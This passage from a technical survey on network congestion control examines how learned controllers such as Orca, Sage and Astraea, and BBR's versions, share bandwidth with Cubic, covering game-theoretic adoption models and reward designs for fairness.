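A designer who tests a new controller on only a few links may miss those where it does the most damage. Ware and colleagues built HarmGen, a program that searches for such links. It describes each candidate network with five numbers: the link's capacity (25 to 400 Mbps), the base RTT (10 to 320 milliseconds), the buffer size (0.25 to 5 BDP), and the numbers of flows using the old and new controllers (one to five of each).

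HarmGen is a *genetic algorithm*, which creates new candidates by combining the best ones so far. It begins with 60 random networks, measures the relative harm on each and keeps the 30 with the most harm. It pairs these up and creates new networks whose values lie between those of their two parents. It also replaces some values at random, so that the search doesn't stay in one part of the range. It stops after 300 experiments.

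To make the test hard, the researchers used Reno and Westwood, two older versions of TCP that rarely harm each other much. The 100 most harmful networks that HarmGen found had scores about 45 percent higher than those from a random search of the same size, but about 28 percent lower than those of the worst 100 from a systematic sweep of 3,500 experiments. With 500 experiments instead of 300, HarmGen found a network worse than any in the sweep.

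A second tool, Mahak, tests about 4 percent of the possible networks and predicts the harm on the rest. The researchers used it to compare the original BBR with BBRv3. On links of around 25 Mbps with an RTT of 10 milliseconds, where the original did the most harm to Cubic, the predicted worst-case harm was 81 percent lower with BBRv3. On fast links with long RTTs, it hardly changed.

HarmGen's highest score for BBR was 0.81, close to the maximum for any mix of up to five flows on each side. For long flows of TCP Prague, a newer protocol that routers can keep in a separate queue from Cubic, the highest score was 0.26. That score came from a test with three flows of each kind, so the Cubic flows still got only about half of an equal share.

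None of these experiments included a learned controller, although HarmGen would suit one well. Its search needs only the network's settings and the resulting throughputs, so it works the same way whether the controller's rule is a formula or a neural network. For now, the evidence on learned controllers comes from simpler tests on a fixed set of networks.

### Deep and shallow buffers

Mazilu and colleagues repeated their two-flow tests with Cubic as one of the flows. The Cubic flow started first on a 100 Mbps link, then the other controller joined it. Both flows had the same base RTT, between 20 and 200 milliseconds. The researchers call a controller friendly if it takes no more of the link's capacity than the Cubic flow does.

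| Beside one Cubic flow | Buffer of 0.2 BDP | Buffer of 1 BDP | Buffer of 4 BDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Dominates at every RTT | Friendlier | Friendly, but usually gets an unfairly small share |
| Sage | Takes more than Cubic, runs differ widely | Gives up most of the link | Gives up most of the link |
| Astraea | Friendly at most RTTs, closest to fair | Friendly, shut out above 140 ms | Friendly, shut out above 60 ms |
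| Vivace | Gets much less than Cubic | Gets much less than Cubic | Gets much less than Cubic |
| BBRv3 | Dominates | Dominates | Fairer at long RTTs |

A learned controller can take more or less than its fair share of capacity when competing with Cubic or BBR, often depending on the size of the buffer. Cubic fills whatever buffer there is, while Astraea slows down as the queue grows.

The straight-line policy used earlier to illustrate Astraea's behaviour (120 Mbps with an empty queue, and 3 Mbps less for every millisecond of delay) can go wrong both ways. When Cubic has filled the buffer, the policy's target is:

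| Buffer | Base RTT of 30 ms | Base RTT of 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 BDP | 6 ms of delay, 102 Mbps | 20 ms of delay, 60 Mbps |
| 1 BDP | 30 ms of delay, 30 Mbps | 100 ms of delay, nothing |
| 4 BDP | 120 ms of delay, nothing | 400 ms of delay, nothing |

With a very small buffer and a short RTT, the policy targets the entire 100 Mbps, and Cubic backs off at every loss. With a large buffer, the same policy stops sending. Astraea itself tolerates more delay. It was shut out completely only at RTTs above 140 milliseconds with a 1 BDP buffer, which adds more than 140 milliseconds of delay when full, and at RTTs above 60 milliseconds with a 4 BDP buffer, which adds more than 240 milliseconds.

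Vivace's utility penalises a *rising* RTT rather than a long one, but Vivace also ends up with less capacity than Cubic. According to Mazilu and colleagues, a single Cubic flow fills the queue only occasionally, so Vivace can often improve its utility by slowing down. Sage also gives way, probably because it learned partly from recordings of protocols that avoid delay.

In *Don't Hate the Player, Hate the Game*, Thaker, Zaharia and Hashimoto (2021) argue that unfairness between congestion controls often results from incompatible utility functions. Their argument fits these results well. Cubic has no term for delay, so a competitor whose utility penalizes delay suffers from the queue through both longer waits and lower throughput. Thaker and colleagues propose that designers declare the utility they are aiming for, so that others can work out in advance how it will interact with theirs.

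A hand-written protocol such as BBRv3 can be just as unfriendly as a learned one. BBRv3 dominated Cubic with the two smaller buffers, though less so at short RTTs, where the timing of BBRv3's probes leaves Cubic more capacity.

Mazilu and colleagues didn't test the learned controllers against BBRv3, so we don't know how they would fare. The results with Cubic are a poor guide because BBR usually keeps a shorter queue, which should help a controller that avoids delay, but also reacts less to losses. The missing comparison matters because Google already uses BBRv3 for all its sites.

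### Who starts first

Orca's results depend on the order in which the flows start. Mazilu and colleagues ran it against Cubic in both orders at a base RTT of 100 milliseconds:

| Buffer | Cubic starts first | Orca starts first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 BDP | Orca dominates | Orca dominates |
| 1 BDP | The flows settle at equal shares | Orca dominates |
| 4 BDP | Orca gets nothing | The shares swing towards and away from equality |

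The cause is the measurement error described earlier. An Orca flow that joins a link already full of Cubic traffic can't measure the true base RTT or capacity, so it holds back its sending rate. If it starts on an empty link, it measures both correctly and gives up little bandwidth when Cubic traffic arrives.

With the middle buffer size, this mistake happens to produce an equal split. That doesn't show that Orca is fair, because the same two flows on the same link split capacity very unequally if Orca starts a few seconds earlier. With the deepest buffer, the mistake leaves Orca with no capacity. A test that always starts Cubic first would therefore make Orca look much fairer to Cubic than it is.

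Which flow started first hardly mattered for the other learned controllers. Vivace got a smaller share than Cubic in either order, and so did Astraea with the two larger buffers. Sage sometimes took most of the link during its start-up phase, but with the two larger buffers it later lost all of it in either order.

With the smallest buffer, Sage also yielded bandwidth, but too slowly to finish before the run ended, as Mazilu and colleagues confirmed by letting the flows run for longer. So at least at this RTT, Sage's apparent aggression with shallow buffers is partly due to when the measurement stopped, which is the problem PACE addresses. The tests at short RTTs call for even more caution, because at 20 milliseconds a whole run lasts 40 seconds and ends before Ware and colleagues would normally have started measuring.

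### One learned flow among many Cubic flows

On a busy link, a learned flow would meet several Cubic flows at once. Mazilu and colleagues tested this on a 100 Mbps link with a base RTT of 30 milliseconds. The learned flow started first, and a growing number of Cubic flows joined at random moments over the next 15 seconds. They measured the ratio of the learned flow's goodput to the Cubic flows' average goodput.

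Orca's ratio was close to 100 with a buffer of 0.2 BDP and below 1 with 4 BDP. If four Cubic flows compete with Orca at the smaller buffer size, each gets less than 1 Mbps, compared with 20 Mbps under equal sharing and 25 Mbps without Orca. The harm is therefore 0.96. Equal sharing with one newcomer would cause a harm of 0.2, so the relative harm is 0.76, out of a possible 0.8.

Sage's ratio with the smallest buffer ranged from 1 to 100, and Astraea's was at least 10 regardless of the number of Cubic flows. BBRv3's was only 2 to 3 with the two smaller buffers. On these shallow-buffered links, Orca and Astraea were considerably less fair to Cubic than BBRv3, which has drawn most of the complaints.

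Astraea's result seems to contradict the two-flow test, where it was friendly at most RTTs with the same buffer size. The shorter RTT may be the reason. A buffer of 0.2 BDP adds at most 6 milliseconds of delay on this path, so a policy that relies mainly on delay has almost no signal of congestion. Astraea also had the advantage of starting first.

With the larger buffers, Vivace and Astraea remained friendly. Sage shared capacity more fairly than it had with the smallest buffer, but it became more aggressive relative to the Cubic flows as their number grew. Sage's designers had found the same trend with three and seven Cubic flows. Mazilu and colleagues suspect that Sage learned to send more aggressively when competition increased, since its training covered only a small number of Cubic flows.

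Part of this trend could also be arithmetic. Suppose a Sage flow always gets 5 Mbps of a 100 Mbps link. Its ratio is 0.05 when one Cubic flow gets the other 95 Mbps, and 0.47 when nine Cubic flows get 10.6 Mbps each. The ratio rises almost tenfold although the Sage flow's rate hasn't changed. Plotting the Sage flow's throughput as well as the ratio would distinguish the two explanations.

A buffer of 4 BDP made BBRv3 fairer at long RTTs against a single Cubic flow, but against several Cubic flows BBRv3 took even more than the 2 to 3 times it got with smaller buffers. The Cubic flows kept the large buffer full, so BBRv3 overestimated the base RTT and set its limit on data in flight too high. A result from a two-flow test may not hold on a link with more flows, even for a protocol whose rules are public.

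### Causing loss on purpose

Orca and Astraea crowd out Cubic even though neither was trained alongside it. Jay and colleagues warned that a policy that was trained alongside TCP might learn to cause losses so that TCP would back off, but they didn't test this.

Aurora's reward shows what such a policy could gain. Suppose a learned flow and a Reno flow share a link equally. The link carries 400 packets per second and has a base RTT of 100 milliseconds. Each flow sends 200 packets per second, so the Reno flow has 20 packets in flight. The learned flow then sends a burst that overflows the buffer. It loses 10 percent of its packets in that monitor interval, which lowers its reward by 200 points, and the Reno flow loses at least one packet.

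Reno halves its window to 10 packets and needs ten round trips to get back to 20. If the learned flow takes all the capacity Reno has given up, it gains 1,000 points in the first interval, 900 in the next and so on, for a total of 5,500. Even if the burst added 100 milliseconds of latency during all ten intervals, the penalty would be only 1,000 points, leaving a net gain of 4,500.

Training could produce this strategy only if it included a competitor that reacts to loss, the reward ignored that competitor's throughput, and later rewards had enough weight to make up for the immediate drop in reward. The policy would also need to be able to send a burst. Jay and colleagues' formula for Aurora sets no limit on a single rate change, so a burst is possible in principle. The version that Mbrice and Liu rebuilt can raise its rate by at most 2.5 percent per interval, so it could overflow only a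 queue that was already nearly full.

The experiments described so far contain no clear case of this behaviour:

- **Orca** produces the same symptoms. Cubic starves beside it when the buffer is small, and Mazilu and colleagues recorded many retransmissions when four Orca flows shared such a link. But Orca trained without competitors, so it can't have learned that Cubic retreats after a loss. A policy that simply doesn't slow down much when it loses packets would have the same effect.
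- **Sage** learned from recordings in which Cubic did react to its competitor. Its reward penalises taking more than a fair share, however, and with larger buffers it gives way to a single Cubic flow.
- **MARLIN** had the kind of reward that could encourage the strategy, but most of its large competitors didn't react to loss, so causing them to lose packets would have gained it little.

*An experimental study of the learnability of congestion control* (Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues, 2014) comes closest to a direct test. It used Remy, the program that searches for a table of rules, to design two controllers. During the design, one competed only with copies of itself, while the other competed with TCP NewReno, a version of Reno, half the time.

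The Remy controller designed only to compete with copies of itself got less than its fair share beside NewReno on a 10 Mbps link. The version designed with NewReno in mind got its fair share, and queueing delay was lower for both flows. So a controller designed alongside TCP can learn to get its share without harming TCP traffic. This is only partly reassuring, because Remy optimises the combined score of the connections in its simulations, whereas a reward that counts only the controller's own throughput gives it more incentive to harm competing flows.

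The warning is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. One way to test it would be to train the same design twice, once beside a live TCP flow and once beside a replay of recorded TCP traffic, which takes up the same capacity but doesn't react. If only the first policy learned to cause extra losses, TCP's reaction would be the most likely reason. Looking for bursts of loss in a finished policy wouldn't settle the question, because bursts can have other causes.

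### What "friendly" leaves out

A flow that gets no bandwidth is perfectly friendly by the definition that Mazilu and colleagues use. The threshold that Ware and colleagues proposed in 2019 is just as one-sided, intentionally. They argue that if a new controller gets 10 Mbps and an older one gets 90, only the user who chose the new controller loses out, so there is no reason to forbid the new controller.

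That is a sensible rule for what to permit, but it doesn't predict what people will use. Ware and colleagues also note that few services will deliberately choose a controller that penalises their own traffic. The exceptions use protocols such as LEDBAT and TCP-Nice, which are meant for background transfers and take only the capacity that others leave over. Someone who installs Astraea for its short queues presumably hasn't chosen to wait, as users of those protocols have.

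Suppose a video service's learned flows get 5 Mbps whenever they share a 100 Mbps link with a Cubic flow. If the service goes back to Cubic, it can expect about 50 Mbps. The other flow drops from 95 Mbps to 50 and the queue gets longer for both, but the change passes the 2019 threshold because the service's traffic does no more harm to the other Cubic flow than Cubic normally does.

The service could instead look for a learned controller that doesn't yield to competing flows. Work with Remy suggests that even a successful one has a drawback. Sivaraman and colleagues call TCP compatibility "a double-edged sword" because the version that could compete with NewReno was too aggressive among copies of itself. Queueing delay there more than doubled, with no gain in throughput. A service whose flows mostly compete with Cubic may accept that, but each service that does so makes delay-avoiding controllers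 less attractive to those still using them.

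## Whether the more aggressive protocol takes over

A service chooses a congestion control mainly for what its own traffic will get. If a protocol that crowds out Cubic gives its first users more throughput, others have a reason to follow, and Cubic could disappear. Cubic replaced Reno in much this way. According to Mishra and colleagues, Cubic was not very friendly to Reno flows, so operators who cared about throughput had little choice but to switch.

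In 2022 they examined whether BBR would replace Cubic in turn. They treated each website as a player that picks whichever of the two protocols gives it more throughput. Dropbox, YouTube and Spotify had given higher throughput as their reason for adopting BBR. They predicted that BBR would not fully replace Cubic, because BBR's advantage shrinks as more flows use it.

### How much BBR takes from Cubic

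The prediction starts from a model of the original BBR. When it shares a link with Cubic, BBR keeps twice its estimated bandwidth-delay product in flight. The estimate is too high because some of Cubic's packets are still in the queue when BBR measures the base round-trip time.

Take the 100 Mbps link with a base RTT of 40 milliseconds, and give it a buffer of 3 BDP, or 1,500 kilobytes. For one flow of each kind, the model's equations give an even split:

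- With the buffer full, the RTT is 160 milliseconds. Each flow gets 50 Mbps and has 1,000 kilobytes in flight, 750 of them in the queue.
- Cubic loses a packet and cuts its window to 700 kilobytes, of which 500 are still in the queue.
- BBR measures the base RTT at this low point. The 500 kilobytes add 40 milliseconds, so it measures 80 instead of 40.
- BBR multiplies 80 milliseconds by 50 Mbps and gets a BDP of 500 kilobytes. Its cap is therefore 1,000 kilobytes, which is what it already has in flight.

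The same equations give BBR 63 percent of the link with a buffer of 2 BDP, 41 percent with 5 and 34 percent with 10.

For larger groups, the model treats all the Cubic flows as one flow and all the BBR flows as another. If the Cubic flows cut their windows at the same moment, BBR's combined share depends only on the buffer size, so adding BBR flows just splits the same share among more of them. If the Cubic flows cut their windows one at a time, more of their data stays in the queue, so BBR overestimates the base RTT by more and gets a larger combined share. Real links should fall between these two cases.

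The model assumes long-lasting flows, equal base RTTs, a link that is always full and a buffer of at least 1 BDP. Mishra and colleagues justify assuming equal RTTs by pointing out that most traffic now comes from servers close to the user. In their tests with one flow of each kind, on links of 50 and 100 Mbps with buffers of up to 30 BDP, the model's predictions were within 5 percent of the measured throughput. An earlier model by Ware and colleagues was off by at least 30 percent with the shallower buffers.

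### Ten flows, two protocols

An invented case keeps the arithmetic simple. Ten flows share a 100 Mbps link. As long as at least one of them uses Cubic, the BBR flows together get 45 Mbps, however many there are. (In the model, that is the result for a buffer of just under 4 BDP if all the Cubic flows back off together.)

| BBR flows | Each BBR flow (Mbps) | Each Cubic flow (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
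| 0 | – | 10.0 |
| 1 | 45.0 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 55.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | – |

Four BBR flows and six Cubic flows form a Nash equilibrium. A BBR flow that switched to Cubic would drop from 11.25 Mbps to 7.9 Mbps, and a Cubic flow that switched to BBR would drop from 9.2 Mbps to 9.0 Mbps. Each BBR flow gets about 2 Mbps more than each Cubic flow, but a Cubic flow can't gain that advantage by switching, because adding a fifth BBR flow lowers the throughput of all of them.

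Three BBR flows are too few for a stable split, since a Cubic flow can go from 7.9 Mbps to 11.25 by switching to BBR. Five are slightly too many, since a BBR flow can go from 9.0 Mbps to 9.2 by returning to Cubic. When all ten flows use BBR, the first to return to Cubic goes from 10 Mbps to 55.

Mishra and colleagues' general proof compares the average BBR flow's throughput with an equal share of the capacity, here 10 Mbps. BBR flows get more than an equal share when few flows use BBR, and exactly an equal share when all of them do. If their average falls below an equal share somewhere in between, the mixture of BBR and Cubic at the crossing point is stable. If it stays above, Cubic flows keep switching to BBR until only BBR is left. Whether the result is a mixture or a takeover therefore depends on how much capacity BBR actually takes.

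To check this, they ran 50 flows over links of 50 and 100 Mbps, tried every mix of the two protocols ten times, and looked for stable mixes, in which no flow would have gained by switching protocols. They found stable mixes where the model had predicted them, except with very deep buffers, where BBR doesn't reach its cap. Deeper buffers favoured Cubic. The stable mix often varied slightly between runs, because switching near the equilibrium changes a flow's throughput very little. Stable mixes also existed in a test with three different RTTs, and the Cubic flows in them were always those with the shortest RTTs.

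Caring about delay may not change an operator's choice of protocol much. In a test with ten flows, queueing delay hardly fell until no Cubic flows remained. If one operator gives up Cubic while others keep it, its traffic still waits in the queue that their flows create.

The same argument applies to any new protocol that gets more than an equal share while few flows use it. Mishra and colleagues tested three others on a 100 Mbps link with ten flows and a buffer of 2 BDP. The second version of BBR and PCC Vivace both got more than an equal share when they were rare. Copa got less in every mix, so nobody would gain by adopting it first. In two-flow tests by Mazilu and colleagues, however, Vivace got less throughput than Cubic at every buffer size, so it is unclear whether throughput alone would make Vivace spread.

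### Short flows and unstable shares

Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's designers at Google, replied to the paper on a public mailing list in 2022. He objected that it considers only long transfers. On real links, web pages and other short flows can cause losses each time they arrive, and Cubic needs time without losses to regrow its window. If a Cubic flow's fair share is 25 Mbps and its RTT is 30 milliseconds, it can't use that share when losses come more often than about every 2 seconds. At 10 Gbps and an RTT of 100 milliseconds, it needs about 40 seconds between losses, the time Cubic's formula takes to regrow a window of 83,000 packets after a 30 percent cut. Cardwell wrote that BBR is meant to withstand such losses rather than to beat Cubic among long flows.

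Another participant asked whether existing flows should slow down when new ones arrive. Cardwell agreed that they should, but objected to how Reno and Cubic do it, because each makes the same cut whether one packet or many were lost in a round trip.

His objection can reverse the prediction. Suppose frequent losses hold every Cubic flow on the ten-flow link to 8 Mbps, and the BBR flows divide the rest. If there are k BBR flows, each gets 8 + 20/k Mbps, which is always more than 8. Cubic flows therefore gain by switching, and the link ends up with BBR alone. Neither side has established empirically how common such links are.

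There is also evidence against a stable mixture among long flows. Srivastava, Fund and Panwar (2023), in *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance*, reported experiments in which BBR took over on some networks. Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, ran ten flows in every mix of BBR and Cubic on a 100 Mbps link with an RTT of 40 milliseconds and a buffer of 1.5 BDP. The BBR flows consistently got more than their proportional share, so by the logic of the 2022 proof, such a link would end up with only BBR. However, for the same buffer, the 2022 equations give the BBR flows about 75 percent of the link if the Cubic flows back off together, and BBR would then stop spreading at eight flows out of ten.

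Scherrer and colleagues think the older models are inaccurate because they assume that the shares settle. With one to five BBR flows out of ten, the shares kept swinging. If Cubic had a large window when BBR measured the base RTT, BBR's estimate was too high, by 34 percent in one run. BBR kept that estimate for ten seconds and used it to set a higher cap, which shrank Cubic's window. By the next measurement, that window was small enough for the queue to empty, so BBR got the right value and lowered its cap, and Cubic grew again. A two-minute average hides these swings, but a transfer of a few seconds may fall entirely within a period when its share is low.

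Researchers disagree about how accurate the models are. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that the earlier model by Ware and colleagues, which Mishra and colleagues had rejected, predicted the original BBR's share closely. Its typical error was 7 percentage points, compared with 22 for a simulation of the kind Scherrer and colleagues favour. The length of the tests may explain part of these results. Sarpkaya and colleagues ran flows for 1,000 seconds and used only the last few hundred, while Mishra and colleagues used two-minute runs. Sarpkaya and colleagues also had to keep their simulations short because of memory limits, perhaps too short for the shares to settle.

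Even the name "BBR" covers different rules. Between two Linux releases, the original version gained an allowance to exceed its cap when acknowledgements arrive in bursts, and a small margin that keeps its rate below the estimated bandwidth. Sarpkaya and colleagues warn that small changes like these can significantly change its behavior.

### What websites run

In 2019 BBR seemed to be replacing Cubic. *The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census* (2019) covered the 20,000 most popular websites. Among the sites whose protocol it could identify, 36 percent used Cubic and 22 percent used BBR, which had been released only three years earlier. Because the BBR sites included some of the largest, the census estimated BBR's share of internet traffic at more than 40 percent.

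Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby*, repeated the census between June and October 2023. In measurements from Ohio, the region with the most BBR, 15.5 percent of all the sites used it, compared with 18 percent in 2019. Cubic's share was 41 percent. They see this as support for the 2022 prediction, which two of them helped make.

The numbers are consistent with a mixture, but they don't show that the game produced it. Only about half the websites were on both lists. Of the sites that used the original BBR in 2019 and could be measured again, 86 percent still used it and 12 percent had gone back to Cubic. (The paper also gives 12 percent as a share of all sites on both lists, which doesn't fit its other figures.) Cloudflare hosted most of the sites that returned to Cubic, so one company's decision may account for much of the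 change. Nobody has published evidence that Cloudflare switched because BBR's throughput advantage had disappeared.

Counting websites also gives a small blog as much weight as YouTube. The 2023 study lists nine of the largest services, which together carry about 56 percent of traffic:

| Congestion control | Services | Share of all traffic |
|---|---|---|
| BBR, any version | Google, Amazon, Prime Video | 20.8% |
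| Reno | Netflix | 13.7% |
| An undocumented protocol | Apple, TikTok, Hulu | 11.0% |
| Cubic | Facebook, Disney+ | 10.9% |

These figures are rough, since a service can use one protocol for video and another for the rest of a page, but they fit poorly with a game with only two options. Netflix used Reno, which is less aggressive than Cubic, for its video. A video stream needs only enough throughput for its picture quality, so Netflix may have had little to gain from a larger share.

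The undocumented protocol is common on sites hosted by Akamai, a large content-delivery company. It sends at a fixed rate for 10 to 20 seconds and then backs off, without waiting for packet loss. Mishra, Tiu and Leong left games with three or more protocols for future work.

Some operators also use different protocols in different regions. About 7 percent of the sites used Cubic in Mumbai, São Paulo or both, but BBR in every other region tested. Amazon's main site, for example, used BBR everywhere except Mumbai. These choices could reflect local network conditions, as the game would predict, but they could equally reflect which company hosts the site there.

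### Ten years of repairs

BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, reached a large part of the internet before anyone had settled how it should share capacity with Cubic. An independent study in 2017 reported that with buffers below 1 BDP, BBR's probes overflowed the queue, the Cubic flows cut their windows, and BBR took the capacity this freed. *When to use and when not to use BBR* (Cao, Jain and colleagues, 2019) found that BBR was often unfair to other flows in the conditions where it performed well. An operator testing only its own throughput would therefore have missed the harm to other flows.

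BBR flows also harmed each other. Duke and Fairhurst write that the first version failed the IETF's requirement to avoid high packet loss, because several BBR flows sharing a buffer smaller than about 1.5 times the bandwidth-delay product lost packets continually.

Google presented a second version of BBR in 2019. It responds to loss and keeps less data in flight, which stopped the swings that Scherrer and colleagues describe. But it overcorrected, and when it competes with Cubic, which keeps causing losses, its limit on data in flight can get stuck at a low value. In most of Scherrer and colleagues' mixes, it got less than its proportional share and was slow to find newly available capacity.

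The third version, from 2023, again probes more aggressively. In the same tests its share was stable but too large. Sarpkaya and colleagues found it close to fair against a single Cubic flow with shallow buffers, but too weak with deep ones. They suspect that RTT explains why other researchers saw it dominate Cubic with a 1 BDP buffer. Cubic recovers slowly from each loss at the 100-millisecond RTT used in those tests, but quickly at 30 milliseconds. None of the models they tested predicts the third version well across buffer sizes.

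These revisions suggest that voluntary repair has limits. Google made BBR gentler, giving up some performance for its own flows, and then took part of it back. Other websites were slow to adopt even the gentler version. Only about 5 percent of the sites using the second version in 2023 had upgraded from the first; most were new to BBR. Google moved quickly, and the 2023 census found the third version on its sites in June, before its public announcement.

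BBR spread without IETF approval, and Cardwell and colleagues' specification of it was still a draft in March 2026. Under the current IETF rules, set out by Duke and Fairhurst, designers who seek approval must evaluate how a new protocol competes with the standard ones, including Cubic, and assess whether it could starve other flows. A significantly negative effect on Cubic counts against the protocol but doesn't disqualify it, because the rules don't require strict friendliness or set a numerical limit on harm.

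Linux's default setting may matter more than the IETF's approval. *Should BBR be the default TCP Congestion Control Protocol?* (2025) notes that no single body has absolute authority over the default, which emerges from the Linux developer community. A new default would switch many operators at once, whereas in the adoption game they can switch one at a time. In the ten-flow example, a link where everyone uses BBR isn't an equilibrium, but it could last for years if nobody checks whether they would do better by going back to Cubic.

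### Why senders slow down at all

Operators could go further than BBR and abandon congestion control altogether. In the game that Akella and colleagues analysed in 2002, the penalty for losing its own packets restrained each flow. The original BBR lowered that penalty because it hardly reacted to loss. The outcome also depends on how routers drop packets. Mishra, Tiu and Leong describe work by Chien and Sinclair on competition between Reno and its predecessor Tahoe, which found that the equilibria could be efficient when routers dropped packets only from a full buffer, but inefficient when routers began dropping them earlier.

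Avramopoulos (2012), in *Architectural innovation*, offers a different explanation for restraint, which is that operators meet again and again. In his example, two flows share a link of 100 units, and each decides in every period whether to use congestion control. The table gives the first flow's throughput:

| | Second flow uses it | Second flow doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First flow uses it | 50 | 10 |
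| First flow doesn't | 90 | 15 |

In a single period, each flow does better without congestion control whatever the other does, so both end up with 15. Repetition changes this if each flow threatens to retaliate. Let α be the value of a unit of throughput in the next period compared with one now. A flow that always cooperates gets 50/(1 − α) in total. If it defects and the other then abandons congestion control for good, it gets 90 + 15α/(1 − α). Cooperation pays if

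α ≥ (90 − 50)/(90 − 15) ≈ 0.53

so the flows only need to value the next period at slightly more than half of the present one.

Avramopoulos himself assumes a milder response, *tit-for-tat*, in which each flow copies what the other did in the previous period. With these numbers, tit-for-tat isn't quite enough to deter defection. A flow that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 90, 10, 90, 10 and so on. The average is still 50, but the larger amount comes first, so the flow gains slightly if earlier payoffs count for more than later ones. Permanent retaliation removes this gain.

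Fear of retaliation probably isn't what keeps congestion control in place. A sender can't tell from its own losses which competitor caused them. Outside measurements can reveal which algorithm a website uses, but the response to BBR doesn't look like punishment, since some services adopted it and many others stayed with Cubic or Reno. Many operators may keep their operating system's default.

Choosing between BBR and Cubic is also a different game from the one in the table. In the table's game, a flow always gains in the short run by abandoning congestion control, so only future consequences can stop this from spreading. On the hypothetical ten-flow link, a flow no longer gains by switching to BBR once four flows have switched, so BBR stops spreading without any threat.

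A protocol that yields to Cubic may instead struggle to spread. Avramopoulos compares adopting Vegas and other delay-avoiding protocols to a *stag hunt*, a game in which everyone does better if all switch, but anyone who switches alone loses. He argues that operators don't adopt these protocols because they aren't sure others will follow. Astraea faces the same obstacle when it competes with Cubic on links with deep buffers.

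## Training controllers to share

Aurora trained alone on a link, with a reward that counted only its own throughput, latency and loss. Designers can add other flows to the training link, and can also make the reward depend on how those flows fare. Some designers train all senders this way at once, while others train a single sender. Each method assumes something about what the other senders will run.

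### One reward for all flows

Astraea's training puts two to five copies of one policy on an emulated link and gives all of them the same reward. Liao and colleagues calculate it for each monitor interval of 30 milliseconds:

0.1 × use − 0.02 × delay − loss − 0.02 × inequality − 0.01 × instability

- Use is the total throughput of all flows divided by the link's capacity.
- Delay is the average latency beyond a small allowance, multiplied by the sending rate.
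- Loss is each flow's lost data divided by its throughput, averaged over the flows.
- Inequality is the standard deviation of the flows' throughputs divided by their total, using averages over the last five intervals.
- Instability is how much each flow's throughput varied over those five intervals, relative to its mean.

If two flows split a 100 Mbps link 90 to 10, the standard deviation is 40 Mbps and the inequality is 0.4. The penalty is 0.008, the same as for leaving 8 percent of the link unused. Such a small penalty can work because the first term counts every flow's throughput. When one Aurora flow takes 100 packets per second from another, its own reward rises by 1,000 points. In Astraea's training, the same shift leaves total throughput unchanged, so even a small penalty lowers the reward. Liao and colleagues found that the average Jain's index hardly changed when they varied the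 coefficient for inequality from 0.05 to 0.35, although the value they list for the trained model, 0.02, is below that range.

They chose not to use Jain's index as the reward because it flattens out near equality. For a split of 60 to 40 the index is 0.038 below its maximum, and for 55 to 45 it is only 0.01 below. A policy would gain very little by closing the last gap. Astraea's measure falls in proportion to the gap, from 0.1 to 0.05. (Liao and colleagues give 0.19 for the 60 to 40 split, roughly what their formula would yield if it divided by the mean instead of the total.)

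The reward has no term for how quickly flows reach equal shares. But training discounts future rewards by 2 percent per interval, so the total reward is higher when flows do so sooner.

### What only the training program knows

A sender can't compute this reward, because it has no access to the link's capacity or the other flows' throughput. Astraea's training therefore uses two neural networks. The *actor* chooses the next congestion window from measurements a sender can make itself, such as its current throughput and latency compared with the best values so far. The *critic* estimates the reward that will follow from that choice. Its inputs also include the link's capacity, base delay and buffer size, the number of flows, and the lowest and highest throughput and window among them. Training shifts the actor towards choices with high estimates. After training, each flow runs only the actor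 and needs no information from the others.

The extra inputs make the critic's estimates more reliable. If one flow enlarges its window and the reward falls, the cause may be something another flow did at the same moment. If the critic had data on only one flow, the other flow's effect would be noise in its estimates.

Liao and colleagues also varied the flows' starting times, running times and RTTs so that the policy couldn't learn just one schedule of arrivals. Buffer sizes ranged from 0.1 to 16 BDP.

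To measure the result, they started three flows 40 seconds apart on a 100 Mbps link with a base RTT of 30 milliseconds and a buffer of 1 BDP:

| | Time to get within 10 percent of the fair share | Standard deviation of throughput after that |
|---|---|---|
| Astraea | 0.41 seconds | 2.1 Mbps |
| Orca | 1.50 seconds | 5.5 Mbps |
| PCC Vivace | 3.44 seconds | 6.0 Mbps |

Astraea had an average Jain's index of 0.991, so flows typically differed from an equal share by about 10 percent. Liao and colleagues also report high indices with 10 to 50 flows on a 600 Mbps link, and with up to 1,000 flows in a different emulator, although they trained the policy with at most five flows.

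### Was the link doing the sharing?

The test links may partly explain these results. Mazilu and colleagues found that the published link settings had fair queueing switched on, which can hide very unequal behaviour by the senders.

Suppose two flows share a 100 Mbps link with a base RTT of 40 milliseconds, and one keeps 750 kilobytes in flight while the other keeps 250. In a shared queue they get 75 and 25 Mbps, and Jain's index is 0.8. If the router instead gives each flow its own queue and serves them in turn, each gets 50 Mbps, because 250 kilobytes is just enough to fill half the link. The index rises to 1 without any change by the senders, and the flow with more data in flight waits longer in its own queue.

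Mazilu and colleagues suspect this explains the fast and equal convergence in the published tests. In their own tests, which used an ordinary first-come queue, they found Astraea's behaviour "very good but not exceptional".

One published result suggests that fair queueing wasn't on throughout. When Liao and colleagues tested Aurora, one flow left the others with no capacity. Fair queueing would have prevented this as long as the others kept sending.

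Fair queueing was probably also off during training. If it had been on, it would have kept the inequality term close to zero whatever the policy did, and the policy would have learned little about sharing. But Astraea shared well within its training range when the Sussex team tested it without fair queueing. The dispute is therefore mainly about how large Astraea's advantage is. The code is public, so someone could settle it by repeating the three-flow test with and without fair queueing.

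### Changing one Aurora at a time

Astraea replaces the whole training process. Mbrice and Liu looked for smaller changes that would make Aurora share better. In their course project, they retrained it with one change at a time:

- **Share penalty:** the reward drops by λ points for every packet per second above the flow's estimated fair share.
- **Extra observations:** the policy also receives an estimate of the number of competing flows and of its own share of the capacity.
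- **Loss penalty:** the reward's coefficient for loss rises from 2,000 to 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000.

They tested the results in a simple simulator, written in Python, with one queue and no real protocol software. The changed flow ran alone for 50 monitor intervals before an unmodified Aurora flow joined it. The averages are over 50 runs:

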